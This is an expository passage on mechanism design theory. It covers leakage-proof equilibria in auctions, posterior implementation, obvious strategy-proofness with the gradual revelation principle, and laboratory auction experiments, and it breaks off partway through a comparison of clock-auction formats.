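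## What survives disclosure when the equilibrium rests on beliefs?

In a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof social choice function, truth-telling remains an ex post equilibrium however much the agents learn. But in a Bayesian equilibrium, truth-telling only has to be best on average over the others' types, so an agent who learns something about those types may no longer want to be honest.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half her value, so in the corresponding direct mechanism they report their values and the winner pays half her report. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$, and her expected payoff is

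$$r\left(v-\frac{r}{2}\right),$$

which is largest at $r=v$. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore reports 0.8 and pays 0.4 if she wins. But if she knew that the other bidder had reported 0.2, she would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1. If she knew that the other report was 0.9, she would report slightly more than that and win at about 0.45. Honesty is best on average, even though for almost any report by the other bidder she would do better with a different one if she knew it.

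Under dominance, illuminating a mechanism can give a reason to lie only to the agents whose moves it reveals, but in a Bayesian equilibrium the agent who learns those moves may also want to lie.

### A leaked bid

Suppose that bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid before making her own, that both of them know this, and that bidder 2 wins ties. If bidder 1 bids $b$, bidder 2 matches it whenever her own value is at least $b$, and otherwise bids less and loses. Bidder 1 then wins with probability $b$ and maximises

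$$(v_1-b)\,b.$$

Bidder 1's best bid is still $v_1/2$. Without the leak, bidder 2 would bid half her value, so a bid of $b$ would win with probability $2b$. The leak halves that probability for any sensible bid, so the best bid stays the same.

The price is now bidder 1's bid, whoever wins, so the seller earns $1/4$ on average instead of $1/3$. Bidder 2 also wins whenever her value lies between $v_1/2$ and $v_1$, so a quarter of the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

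| Expected payoff | No leak | Certain leak |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Bidder 2 | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| Seller | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total | 2/3 | 5/8 |

These figures follow from the formulas that *Auctions and Leaks* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2017) derives for a leak with probability $p$. Revenue is then $1/3-p/12$. Bidder 1's bid doesn't depend on $p$ when values are uniform, though it can for other distributions.

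They also tested the predictions on 192 students in Jena, with values between 20 and 120. In the first-price auctions, first bidders bid much the same whatever the probability of a leak. Second bidders who saw a bid below their own value won at a profit 97.4% of the time, although some bid more than they needed to. Without leaks, the first-price auction earned the seller about 6 units more than the second-price auction. When a leak was certain and each bidder was equally likely to bid first or second, it earned about 4 units less.

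### Equilibria that ignore leaks

A designer can't always prevent such leaks. Some bidders in online auctions intercept others' bids, and traders with fast connections can react to orders before slower traders do. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study a designer who chooses the game but not who observes whose moves. The results below come mainly from their revised version of 2026. (The 2025 draft gives the seller's revenue in the leaked first-price auction as 1/6 instead of 1/4, which leaves out what bidder 1 pays when she wins.)

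In their model, one or more players move at each stage, and everyone sees all the moves from earlier stages. Moves at the current stage may also leak. A *leakage order* ranks the players by how much they see. Each player sees the current moves of those ranked below her before choosing her own, while players of equal rank don't see each other's. The players share a probability distribution over the possible orders, and each knows whose moves she will see. The order is independent of their types, and the designer can't make the rules depend on it.

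The solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It resembles sequential equilibrium, but where Bayes' rule doesn't apply, it doesn't require beliefs to come from small mistakes by the players.

Let $s_i(\theta_i)$ be player $i$'s equilibrium strategy in the game without leaks. This equilibrium is *leakage-proof* if, for every such distribution over leakage orders, the game with leaks has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium $\hat{s}$ in which

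$$\hat{s}_i(\theta_i)(h,a)=s_i(\theta_i)(h)$$

for every public history $h$ and every set $a$ of leaked moves that can arise when the players follow $s$. Players may use what they see, but as long as they have kept to the original strategies, they do best by ignoring it.

The second-price auction has a leakage-proof equilibrium in which everybody bids her value. But if bidder 2 sees a bid above her own value, any losing bid is equally good for her, and her choice determines what bidder 1 pays. Other equilibria therefore exist alongside the truthful one. In the Jena experiment, Fischer and colleagues classified 53% of participants in this position as mostly bidding their value, 27% as bidding just below the other bid, and 20% as bidding close to zero. Efficiency fell as leaks became more likely.

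### Why robust payoffs require such an equilibrium

A player's *interim payoff* is the payoff she expects once she knows her own type. Häfner and colleagues prove that a game can deliver given interim payoffs under every leakage structure if and only if, after pruning, it has a leakage-proof equilibrium that delivers them. The theorem still holds if the designer adds further conditions, such as a particular allocation of the item for each type profile.

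One direction is simple because, if everybody ignores leaks, play and payoffs are the same as they would be without leaks. The argument for the other direction uses very rare leaks.

1. Suppose that with probability $1-\eta$ nothing leaks. With the remaining probability, one randomly chosen player sees everyone else's current moves and knows that she does. The others see nothing and can't tell whether anyone is watching.
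2. Consider how the players behave when they see nothing, and let $\eta$ approach zero. Because the game is finite, some sequence of these strategies converges to a limit. The limiting strategies deliver the required interim payoffs in the game without leaks.
3. Suppose a player could gain by reacting to a leak when the others follow the limiting strategies. If $\eta$ is small enough, the others' actual strategies are so close to the limit that most of this gain remains. By ignoring the leak she would already get almost her required payoff, so by reacting she would get more than that.
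4. But the game has to give her the required payoff under every leakage structure, including when she is the informed player. If she could get more by reacting, she would not be playing optimally. The gain in step 3 is therefore impossible, and ignoring leaks is optimal.

A player who deviates in the pruned game looks to the others like an honest player of some other type, so the others keep following their original strategies.

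Step 4 depends on the informed player's payoff, so fixing the final allocation and the seller's revenue isn't enough. In an example by Häfner and colleagues, two bidders each value an item at 1 with probability 4/5 and at 5 with probability 1/5. They play rock-paper-scissors and then report their values. If one reports 5 and the other 1, the high bidder wins the item and pays 1 if she won the game, 3 if she drew and 5 if she lost.

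Reporting truthfully is dominant once the game is over, but a bidder with value 5 who sees the other bidder's hand in time will choose the hand that beats it. She expects 16/5 if she can see the other bidder's hand, 8/5 if neither can see the other's, and 0 if only the other bidder can see hers. Under every leakage order, the item still goes to a bidder with the highest value and the seller still expects 9/5, the most that any auction could earn. The auction therefore remains efficient and optimal for the seller even though the players respond to leaks.

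The theorem also relies on the players' uncertainty about the order. Häfner and colleagues construct a two-player game that delivers the same social choice function under every commonly known order, but the players' behavior depends on the order. If player 1 can see player 2's moves, she reveals her type in the opening stage and player 2 reports afterwards. Otherwise, they report at the same time. No equilibrium that delivers this social choice function is leakage-proof, because when they report at the same time, player 1 would use player 2's report if she could see it.

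### The Dutch auction

In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Until then, a bidder learns only that nobody has accepted, so her plan amounts to a price at which to accept. The Dutch auction is therefore strategically equivalent to the sealed-bid first-price auction and has the same Bayesian equilibria.

Learning that the item is still for sale doesn't change the best plan. Suppose again that values are uniform and that bidder 2 plans to accept at half her value. If the price has fallen to $p\le 1/2$, bidder 2's value must be below $2p$. Bidder 1's expected payoff from accepting at a price $b\le p$ is now

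$$(v_1-b)\,\frac{b}{p}.$$

Dividing by $p$ scales the expected payoff at each of these prices by the same factor, so $v_1/2$ is still the best price unless the price has already fallen below it. The original calculation already took this information into account, because a bid matters only if the other bidder hasn't already won.

The two formats differ once moves can leak. If a sealed bid leaks, the informed bidder can beat it by a small amount. In the Dutch auction, she sees only whether the other bidder is accepting the current price. If he is, she can't offer slightly more, because the price has already fallen. She can only accept as well, which gives her at most an even chance of winning if the auctioneer breaks ties at random.

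The resulting chance of winning still gives her a reason to wait longer than she otherwise would, and bidders who fear a leak have a reason to accept earlier. The Dutch auction with random tie-breaking is therefore not leakage-proof either. The 2025 draft proposes leaving the item unsold after a tie, so that a bidder gains nothing by copying another's acceptance.

In the 2026 version, bidders instead decide one at a time, in a fixed order, whether to accept. Each answer is public, and an acceptance ends the auction. Since nobody else moves at that stage, a bidder cannot learn another's current move before she answers. The drawback is that the designer must break ties in favour of particular bidders.

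Two auctions with the same reduced normal form can respond differently to leaks, because the reduced normal form omits how the moves are divided into stages, and that division determines what a leak can reveal.

A bidder who cares about privacy for its own sake has no clear reason to prefer either the sealed-bid or the descending format. *Private From Whom?* (2025) compares auction protocols by what they reveal to the bidders and to the auctioneer. For the first-price auction, no protocol reveals less to both than the sealed-bid version does, and the same is true of the descending version.

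### Does protection against leaks require dominance?

A dominant-strategy equilibrium of a simultaneous auction is leakage-proof, since honesty is optimal whatever the others do. The Dutch auction with a fixed order is also leakage-proof, although it has no dominant strategies. Whether the seller can gain from using leakage-proof auctions that lack dominant strategies depends on how many units she is selling.

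With a single unit, a dominant-strategy mechanism can earn as much as the sequential Dutch auction. The Dutch auction earns as much as the best Bayesian mechanism without leaks, and Häfner and colleagues show that no auction can earn more under any shared distribution over leakage orders. If the bidders' values come from the same sufficiently regular distribution, a second-price auction with the right reserve price earns the same revenue.

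With several units, the seller may earn less by requiring dominant strategies. In one example, two bidders compete for two identical units, and each bidder's values for the first and second unit are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). The best dominant-strategy mechanism earns $38/9$, while the best Bayesian mechanism earns $191/45$, about half a percent more.

Häfner and colleagues reach the higher figure with a public sequence of questions. They first ask bidder 1 whether she has the highest type, then ask bidder 2 the same. They then ask any bidder who said no whether she has the middle type, again starting with bidder 1. The answers determine the payments and the lotteries over the two units. Since only one bidder moves at a time, the mechanism is leakage-proof. A bidder who hears the earlier answers still doesn't know everything about the other's type, and the mechanism relies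 on this remaining uncertainty to give her an incentive to answer truthfully.

The advantage disappears under a stronger regularity condition. If the *virtual value* of each unit rises with the bidder's type, some dominant-strategy mechanism earns the maximum. A unit's virtual value is what selling it to a given type adds to the seller's revenue, after allowing for the lower prices that higher types must then receive. The example violates this condition because the virtual value of a second unit falls from 1 for the lowest type to −1 for the middle type.

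These revenue limits also hold only if the players share a correct view of how likely leaks are. If each bidder in a first-price auction wrongly believes that the other sees their bid, both may bid more than they would without leaks. In an example where values start at 1/2 and have no upper limit, a bidder with value 4.5 bids 1.5 instead of about 1.17, and the seller earns more than the usual maximum. With uniform values between 0 and 1, however, the same mistake leaves her with about 0.385 instead of 0.417, even with the best reserve price.

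### Learning moves and learning types

An ex post equilibrium also survives disclosure of players' types, but it may not survive a leak of their moves if they randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Neither player has private information, so the equilibrium is trivially ex post. But it isn't leakage-proof, because a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can always win.

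An ex post equilibrium is leakage-proof if the players don't randomise. No player could gain by deviating even if she knew everyone's type, and from the types she could already work out what the others will do. Seeing their moves therefore can't make a deviation profitable.

The converse fails for sequential mechanisms. The leakage-proof Dutch auction isn't an ex post equilibrium, because a bidder who knew the other's value would wait until just before the other was due to accept. Leaks don't give her that warning, because at each price they reveal at most the other bidder's current action, when it is too late to use the information.

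In a one-stage mechanism with private values, leakage-proofness does imply ex post equilibrium. A player who sees all the others' moves knows everything that could affect her payoff, so if her strategy is still optimal, she has nothing to gain from also knowing their types.

### Posterior equilibrium

If one agent's information affects another's payoff, a leaked move also matters for what it reveals about types. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, consider two parties who exchange information about a possible joint venture before they sign a contract. They call a decision rule *posterior implementable* if some mechanism implements it in a Bayesian equilibrium where neither party wants to change their own message after seeing the other's.

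For example, suppose each partner observes a signal that is uniform between 0 and 1. The venture is worth her own signal plus half the other's, minus 0.75. Each partner says yes if her signal is at least 0.4, and they go ahead if both say yes. A "yes" from the other partner then implies an average signal of 0.7. If both signals are 0.45, each partner expects

$$0.45+\frac{0.7}{2}-0.75=0.05$$

and is willing to sign. If the other had said no, her own answer would have made no difference, so she has nothing to regret in that case either.

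If the partners report their signals truthfully instead of answering yes or no, and the decision rule stays the same, each learns that the other's signal is exactly 0.45. The venture is then worth $0.45+0.225-0.75=-0.075$ to each, and both would rather have reported something lower. Because truthful reports reveal too much, the revelation principle fails for posterior implementation. Green and Laffont note that smaller message sets make it easier to keep the players satisfied, but limit how closely the decision can follow their information. They prove that with two players and two possible decisions, the probability of going ahead can take essentially only two values.

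With private values, posterior implementation coincides with what they call Nash implementation, in which strategies must remain optimal when everybody knows all the types. In general, posterior implementation is weaker than ex post implementation. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, give an example in which posterior implementation is possible even though ex post implementation is impossible for almost all preferences of the kind they study.

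Häfner and colleagues extend the idea to games with several stages. In a *sequential posterior equilibrium*, a player's strategy must remain optimal at every stage even if she sees the others' moves at that stage before making her own and expects to do the same at later stages. They prove that, in a pruned game, an equilibrium is leakage-proof if and only if it is a sequential posterior equilibrium.

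An equilibrium is leakage-proof exactly when no player would gain by deviating after seeing all the others' current moves. The condition is necessary because a leakage-proof equilibrium has to survive the case where one player sees all of those moves. It is sufficient because a player who sees only some of them is uncertain which of several fully observed situations she is in, and a plan that is optimal in all of them is also optimal on average. The designer therefore only needs to check this condition for each player, rather than examine every leakage order and every belief about it.

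However, she can't restrict this check to direct mechanisms. With private values, truth-telling in a direct mechanism is leakage-proof only if the social choice function is strategy-proof. The Dutch auction's outcomes, including the payments, don't meet that condition. Asking the bidders for their values simultaneously would produce the same outcomes if nothing leaked, but a bidder who saw another's report would have a reason to lie.

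## Why does obvious strategy-proofness need its own revelation principle?

Truth-telling can be obviously dominant in a game tree but merely dominant in the direct mechanism for the same social choice function. A designer who wants obvious dominance therefore can't restrict her search to direct mechanisms and needs another class to search.

### Worst case against best case

Let $s_i(\theta_i)$ be agent $i$'s honest plan and $\sigma_i$ a deviation. An *earliest point of departure* is an information set $h_i$ that play can reach under both plans and where they prescribe different actions for the first time. In the definition by Li, the strategy $s_i$ is obviously dominant if

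$$\min_{\sigma_{-i}} u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma_{-i}'} u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}'),\theta_i\big)$$

for every type, every deviation and every earliest point of departure. Both $\sigma_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}'$ range over all the plans of the others that let play reach $h_i$. Chance moves count as moves by others, so the worst and best cases cover luck as well. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

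Ordinary dominance compares a strategy with a deviation against the same $\sigma_{-i}$, whereas obvious dominance allows the others to behave differently in the two cases. Obvious dominance implies dominance, because if the strategy's worst case is at least as good as the deviation's best case, then the strategy does at least as well as the deviation against every fixed $\sigma_{-i}$.

Bade and Gonczarowski illustrate the difference with a bidder who values an item at 4. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, she might bid 4, lose, and get 0. If she bids 6 and everybody else bids 0, she wins the item for free and gains 4. Honest bidding fails the test because 0 is less than 4. She would also have gained 4 by bidding 4 against those zeros, but the test doesn't hold the other bids fixed when it compares her two options.

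Now suppose a clock raises the price while bidders drop out one at a time. A bidder who leaves has lost, and the last one remaining wins at the current price. If the bidder leaves at 3, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to leave at 4, she gets at least 0, so staying passes. At 4, leaving gives her 0 and staying can't give her more. Truth-telling therefore passes at every price.

Whether truth-telling is obviously dominant in an ascending auction can depend on whether a bidder who leaves can still win. In Wang and Zheng's ascending auction, truth-telling was dominant but not obviously dominant, because a bidder who left at 3 could still win at that price through the random tie-break and gain 1.

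### What goes wrong in the direct mechanism

The sealed-bid and clock auctions have the same reduced normal form, as Li notes, if bidders in the clock auction only use plans of the form "stay until the price reaches $p$". Therefore, no condition on the reduced normal form can distinguish them.

In the direct mechanism, each agent makes her only decision before learning anything, so every earliest point of departure moves to the start. The minimum and maximum are then taken over everything the others might do in the whole game, instead of only what is still possible at $h_i$, so the minimum can fall and the maximum can rise.

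This happens to agent 2 in the serial dictatorship over a, b and c. When agent 1 takes an item publicly, agent 2 can take whichever of the remaining two she prefers and is sure to get it. Now consider the direct mechanism, and suppose agent 2's true ranking is abc. If she reports this truthfully and agent 1 takes a, she gets b. If she reports bac and agent 1 takes b, she gets a. So her best outcome from lying is better than her worst outcome from honesty.

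### Who needs obvious dominance?

Li gives two reasons for wanting the stricter condition. One concerns agents who can't reason case by case. Suppose a bidder knows what she may be asked, what she may answer, and which outcomes might follow each answer, but not how these outcomes depend on the other bids. She can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, whatever she bids, she either wins and pays no more than her bid or loses and pays nothing.

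Truthful bidding isn't dominant in a third-price auction. If a bidder's value is 4 and the others bid 5 and 0, she loses by bidding 4 but wins and pays nothing by bidding 6. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that a cognitively limited agent can't distinguish from the real one. Laboratory subjects play the dominant strategy more often in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

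Li's other reason concerns designers whom the agents can't fully trust. In a sealed-bid auction, the winner may be unable to check that the second-highest bid was genuine. Suppose the designer communicates privately with one agent at a time, and can commit only to promises that the agent receiving them could catch her breaking. She can then implement in dominant strategies exactly those social choice functions that are obviously strategy-proof.

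Obvious strategy-proofness also gives some protection against group deviations. If a coalition deviates and every member strictly gains, one member must have been the first to depart from her honest plan. At that point, her deviation led to a better outcome than honesty would have, which contradicts obvious dominance. In *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025) strengthen the condition by applying the worst-against-best comparison directly to joint deviations. They find that this rules out no further social choice functions.

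### The gradual revelation principle

In place of the direct mechanism, Bade and Gonczarowski use a *gradual revelation mechanism*, which is a gradual mechanism with a few extra restrictions. It has five properties:

1. Every information set contains a single decision point, so agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves.
2. No agent moves twice in a row.
3. Every move offers at least two actions.
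4. Actions are sets of types, as in every gradual mechanism.
5. If an agent can already make sure of an outcome, or of one among several outcomes that are equally good for all her possible types, she does so at once and reveals her whole type.

By the gradual revelation principle, a social choice function is obviously strategy-proof if and only if some gradual revelation mechanism implements it with truth-telling as an obviously dominant strategy.

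Checking such a mechanism doesn't require looking at strategies at all. Let agent $i$ move at point $h$. Truth-telling is obviously dominant if and only if, at every such point,

$$f(\theta)\;R(\theta_i)\;f(\theta')$$

for all type profiles $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that fit everybody's claims at $h$ and in which $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ choose different actions there. Strategy-proofness requires this inequality only when the other agents' types are the same in both profiles. Here the others' types may differ too, as long as they fit what the others have already said.

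### Converting a mechanism step by step

One direction of the principle is immediate because a gradual revelation mechanism is itself a mechanism. The other requires converting an arbitrary obviously strategy-proof mechanism into a gradual revelation mechanism that is still obviously strategy-proof. The following tree is a roundabout version of the serial dictatorship.

```
1 takes nothing ── 2 takes any item
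1 takes c ──────── 2 takes a or b
1 passes ─┬─ 2 takes c ── 1 takes a or b
          └─ 2 passes ─── 1 takes a or b ── 2 takes one of the rest
```

After passing, agent 1 doesn't learn whether agent 2 took c, so her two later decision points form one information set. Truth-telling is obviously dominant for both agents. If agent 1 doesn't like c best, she can pass and be sure of getting her favourite. If agent 2 passes, c will still be available later, so passing can't leave her worse off than taking c now.

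The steps below come from the proof by Bade and Gonczarowski, except that pruning comes earlier here.

The designer prunes "takes nothing", which no type would choose. Pruning only removes possible outcomes, so it cannot worsen the worst case from honesty or improve the best case from a deviation. Li calls this the pruning principle.

**Disclosing all earlier moves** tells agent 1 whether agent 2 took c. This gives her new plans, such as taking a if c is gone and b otherwise. But it doesn't create new paths through the tree, because each path was already possible under some combination of the old plans. The test only compares the end of one path with the end of another, so the new plans add no comparisons. Dividing an information set also leaves fewer possible continuations at each part, which again can only help honesty pass the test.

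The designer **relabels** each action as a set of rankings, changing only the names. Agent 1's "takes c" becomes {cab, cba}, and "passes" becomes the set of the other four rankings.

**Let agents finish.** If agent 1 has ranking abc, she is sure from the start that she can get a, but she has to wait for agent 2 before she can take it. The designer gives her a new action, {abc}, which leads to a copy of the subtree that used to follow "passes". In the copy, the designer deletes every action that an honest agent 1 with ranking abc would not take. The designer then adds similar actions for agent 1's other types and does the same for agent 2.

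This step needs checking because two types that used to choose the same action may now separate earlier. Suppose one type, $\theta_i$, is sure of an outcome $y$, and call the other $\theta_i'$. On any path where the two used to separate later, the old test guaranteed that honesty gave $\theta_i'$ an outcome at least as good as $y$, since she could get $y$ by imitating $\theta_i$. On any path where they never separated, she got $y$. Honesty is therefore still at least as good for her as the new action. By the same reasoning, $\theta_i$ has no reason to imitate $\theta_i'$.

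The designer merges an agent's consecutive moves and removes moves with only one action. Nobody acts between the merged moves, so the same outcomes can follow each choice and the test involves the same comparisons. Removing a move with only one action changes nothing because the agent had no chance to deviate there.

In the example, agent 1 ends up announcing her whole ranking in public, and then agent 2 announces hers. Agent 2 still knows which item is gone before she speaks. Her incentives depend only on this information, which is all that the direct mechanism lacks.

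Several people supplied parts of this procedure. Bade and Gonczarowski credit Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, who studied stable matching in 2015, with showing that a designer can assume public moves and actions labelled by types (properties 1 and 4). Pycia and Troyan independently proved a weaker form of property 5 in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, first circulated in 2016 and published in revised form as Pycia and Troyan (2023).

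### Why disclosure is harmless here

Disclosing moves can stop a strategy from being dominant, but not from being obviously dominant, because obvious dominance already allows for every reaction by the others. If every move is public, the two conditions coincide. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024) prove this in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* as part of a more general theorem. Suppose truth-telling is dominant in a gradual mechanism with public moves. Take any point where agent $i$ moves, and consider the others' worst replies for her if she is honest there and their best replies for her if she lies. Because the others see her move, a single set of plans can contain both kinds of reply. Honesty must be optimal even against those plans, so its worst outcome for her must be at least as good as the best outcome from lying, which is what obvious dominance requires.

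If the designer hides moves instead, the agents' honest plans remain dominant as long as the agents can still follow them. But the plans may stop being obviously dominant, as agent 2's did when she could no longer see which item was gone.

Some social choice functions need a mixture of ordinary and obvious dominance. In the theorem by Arribillaga and colleagues, the designer divides the agents into groups. Each agent takes the plans of her own group as given and applies the worst-against-best comparison only to the plans of outsiders. This is ordinary dominance when all agents are in one group and obvious dominance when each agent is in a group of her own.

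In their example, five voters choose between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 vote first, without seeing each other's votes. If they agree, their choice wins. If only voter 1 votes for x, voter 3 decides. If only voter 2 votes for x, voters 4 and 5 also vote simultaneously, and x wins if both support it.

Suppose voter 1 prefers x. If voter 2 votes for x, voter 1 elects x at once by voting honestly. If voter 2 votes for y, voter 1 elects y at once by voting dishonestly. Honesty is therefore at least as good in either case, whatever voters 3, 4 and 5 do. But if voter 1 can't take voter 2's vote as given, the worst outcome she can get from honesty is y and the best she can get from lying is x. No mechanism makes this voting rule obviously strategy-proof. The designer can get the intermediate property for the groups {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}, but only by keeping some votes secret.

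### Round tables

Mackenzie (2020) proves a revelation principle with fewer restrictions on the final mechanism. A *round table mechanism*, where agents take turns making public announcements about their types, has to satisfy only properties 1 and 4 of a gradual revelation mechanism, so an agent may speak twice in a row or delay revealing something that no longer matters to her.

Because all announcements are public, it is enough to check ordinary dominance. Mackenzie uses this to show that a deterministic social choice function is obviously strategy-proof if and only if some round table mechanism implements it with dominant truth-telling. Arribillaga and colleagues add in their paper on groups that, in a round table, the group versions of both conditions are equivalent to these as well. Computer scientists can also treat the format as a tree of queries and compare payoffs wherever two types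 give different answers. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) defines obvious strategy-proofness in this way.

Mackenzie also covers random rules, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each type profile. Any random rule with an obviously strategy-proof implementation, in Mackenzie's probabilistic sense, has one in which the designer draws a round table mechanism at random and the agents then play it. For example, the designer can draw the order of a serial dictatorship by lot and then let the agents announce their rankings in that order.

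For deterministic rules, Mackenzie's version also applies when agents randomise and when the game tree comes from a wider class than usual. It requires no assumptions about what agents remember. Li assumed perfect recall, but Bade and Gonczarowski had already dropped that assumption.

Memory matters because of the disclosure step. If an agent could pass through the same information set twice on one path without noticing, she would have to act the same way both times. Disclosure would let her act differently the second time, creating a new path. Pruning before disclosure avoids this problem because every remaining path is one that honest agents of some types already followed in the original mechanism, so the original test already compared the outcomes of these paths.

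### Two voting rules

The principle makes impossibility proofs short because somebody has to move first, in public, and with a real choice. Suppose voters choose a whole number, such as the number of hours a library opens, and have *single-peaked* preferences. Each voter has an ideal number and likes other numbers less the further they lie from it on either side. Choosing the median of the ideal numbers is strategy-proof, but Bade and Gonczarowski show that it is not obviously strategy-proof with three or more voters.

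Suppose the first of three voters to move has an ideal point of 4. If she is honest and the other two both name 9, the median is 9. If she chooses any other action and the other two both name 4, the median is 4. The best outcome she can get by lying is therefore better for her than the worst she can get by being honest, so honesty is not obviously dominant. This argument doesn't depend on how the mechanism continues or on the exact question she faces, so it rules out every gradual revelation mechanism. By the revelation principle, no other mechanism can work either.

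Choosing the *lowest* ideal point does work, provided there is a lowest possible one. The designer starts there and moves up one number at a time, asking each voter in turn whether to stop, and chooses the number at which someone first says "stop". Suppose again that a voter's ideal point is 4, and the designer has reached 2. If she stops, she gets 2. If she continues and plans to stop at 4, the result will be 2, 3 or 4, so she can't do worse. If the designer reaches 4, she stops and gets her ideal point.

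This is much like the clock auction, and the direct mechanism fails here for a similar reason. If the voter reports 4, someone else may report 1, and the result is 1. If she reports 5 and the lowest of the other reports is 4, the result is 4.

The two rules differ in what a single voter can guarantee. Bade and Gonczarowski prove a lemma about any gradual revelation mechanism in which truth-telling is obviously dominant. Suppose an outcome $y$ can still follow two different actions of the agent who is about to move, and $y$ is the best remaining outcome for one of the types she might have. Then one of her actions must guarantee $y$ or something equally good for all her types. Otherwise an honest agent of that type might end up with something worse, while $y$ could still follow an action she didn't choose.

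With only two candidates, a voter has just two possible types, so she makes at most one choice, between two actions. At least one of them must settle the election, because the lemma rules out both candidates still being able to win after either action. The mechanism must therefore go from voter to voter, offering each the chance to elect a particular candidate immediately or to pass, until some last voter chooses between the two candidates. This rules out majority rule among three or more voters, since the first voter can't settle the election. A mechanism of this form can still implement a rule that elects a candidate only if everybody prefers her, because each voter can veto her in turn.

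For single-peaked preferences, Bade and Gonczarowski consider rules that respect unanimity, meaning they select the voters' ideal point whenever all voters share one. The obviously strategy-proof ones are essentially *dictatorships with safeguards against extremism*. One agent chooses freely within a central range but needs the consent of others to go beyond it, and the further she goes, the more people must consent. The rules that always choose the lowest or the highest ideal point are special cases.

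### A class of mechanisms, not a mechanism

The ordinary revelation principle gives the designer one mechanism to check for each social choice function, but the gradual version gives her a whole class, because she still has to decide who speaks first, which sets of types to offer, and who speaks next after each answer. Arribillaga and colleagues consider this the main difficulty in working with obvious strategy-proofness. If truth-telling fails in one round table, the designer can't conclude that it fails in the others unless, as with median voting, she has an argument that covers them all. She wouldn't have to search through them if she could test the social choice function alone.

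Theorists have narrowed the class further for particular problems. Li shows that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a *personal-clock auction* when each agent is either in or out of an allocation and pays or receives money. In such an auction, each agent faces her own price, which gets worse for her until she quits or the auction ends. Li's result covers the sale of a single item but not of several different ones. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that an auction of two or more goods cannot be obviously strategy-proof if it always gives each good to the bidder who values it most and charges losers nothing.

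They think this partly counts against the concept. Suppose a bidder values a bottle of wine at 4 and a violin at 10, and the two are sold in separate clock auctions, perhaps months apart. The other bidders for the violin know nothing about the wine auction. When the price of the wine reaches 3, she should clearly stay in. But if she leaves, she might later get the violin for free, and if she stays, she might lose both. Staying is therefore not obviously dominant, although it's hard to see why a second auction should make the first more confusing.

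By contrast, when each agent is to be assigned one house without money, obvious strategy-proofness admits mechanisms that few people would call obvious. Pycia and Troyan at first claimed that every efficient obviously strategy-proof mechanism was equivalent to a form of barter in which at most two agents are active at a time. Bade and Gonczarowski then found one with three active agents. It offers agent 1 three of four houses, and if she declines them all, she must prefer the fourth. The designer can then rule out that house for agent 2 and bring in agent 3 to compete for it, while agents 1 and 2 are still waiting. Pycia and Troyan corrected their result, but their new characterisation did not provide a way to construct the mechanisms.

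## Do people play equivalent mechanisms alike?

A sealed-bid second-price auction and a clock auction with hidden exits have the same reduced normal form, and truthful bidding is dominant in both. In the laboratory, however, people come much closer to truthful bidding in the clock auction. Obvious dominance is one explanation, but later experiments suggest that it accounts for only part of the difference.

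### Two versions of the same rule

Li divided 144 students into 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed-bid auctions for a money prize, and the other half played ten clock auctions. Each bidder knew only her total value for the prize, which was the sum of a draw between $10 and $110 shared by the whole group and a private draw between $0 and $20.

Each group then played ten more auctions with an unusual rule. The highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than a hidden amount X, between $0 and $3. If she won, she paid the second-highest bid plus X. Almost no one could have seen this format before, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from familiarity with clock auctions.

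The table shows the average distance, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. It would be zero if everybody bid truthfully.

| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, rounds 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, rounds 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Auction with X, rounds 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Auction with X, rounds 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

These errors are large. With truthful bidding, the winner of an ordinary auction would expect a profit of about $4.

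The same groups also played serial dictatorships over four prizes whose money values everyone could see. When players submitted rankings, 36% of games ended in an outcome that truthful play would not have produced. When they took turns picking a prize, 7% did. Li later had 404 new participants play a serial dictatorship once, for stakes twelve times as high, and the figures were 40% with rankings and 8% with turns. The most common mistake was to list the best two prizes in the wrong order.

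Truth-telling was obviously dominant only in the clock auctions and when players took turns, so the results fit the theory. But the versions also differed in other ways. Li's clock displayed the number of remaining bidders, which let bidders follow plans that no sealed bid can express. Bidders in the clock auctions also watched the price rise.

### Taking the clock auction apart

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) published a replication that changed these features one at a time. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) uses their results to argue that obvious dominance misses an important source of simplicity. Four of the replication's formats matter most here.

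| Format | Bidders decide | Clock | Rivals' exits | Truth obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | in advance | none | hidden | no |
| Passive clock | in advance | shown afterwards | hidden | no |
| Blind clock | as the price rises | live | hidden | yes |
| Open clock | as the price rises | live | shown | yes |

With the passive clock, bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a price rise on the screen. Each bidder drops out automatically when the price reaches her bid. Nobody can act while the clock runs, so the game tree is the same as in the sealed-bid auction.

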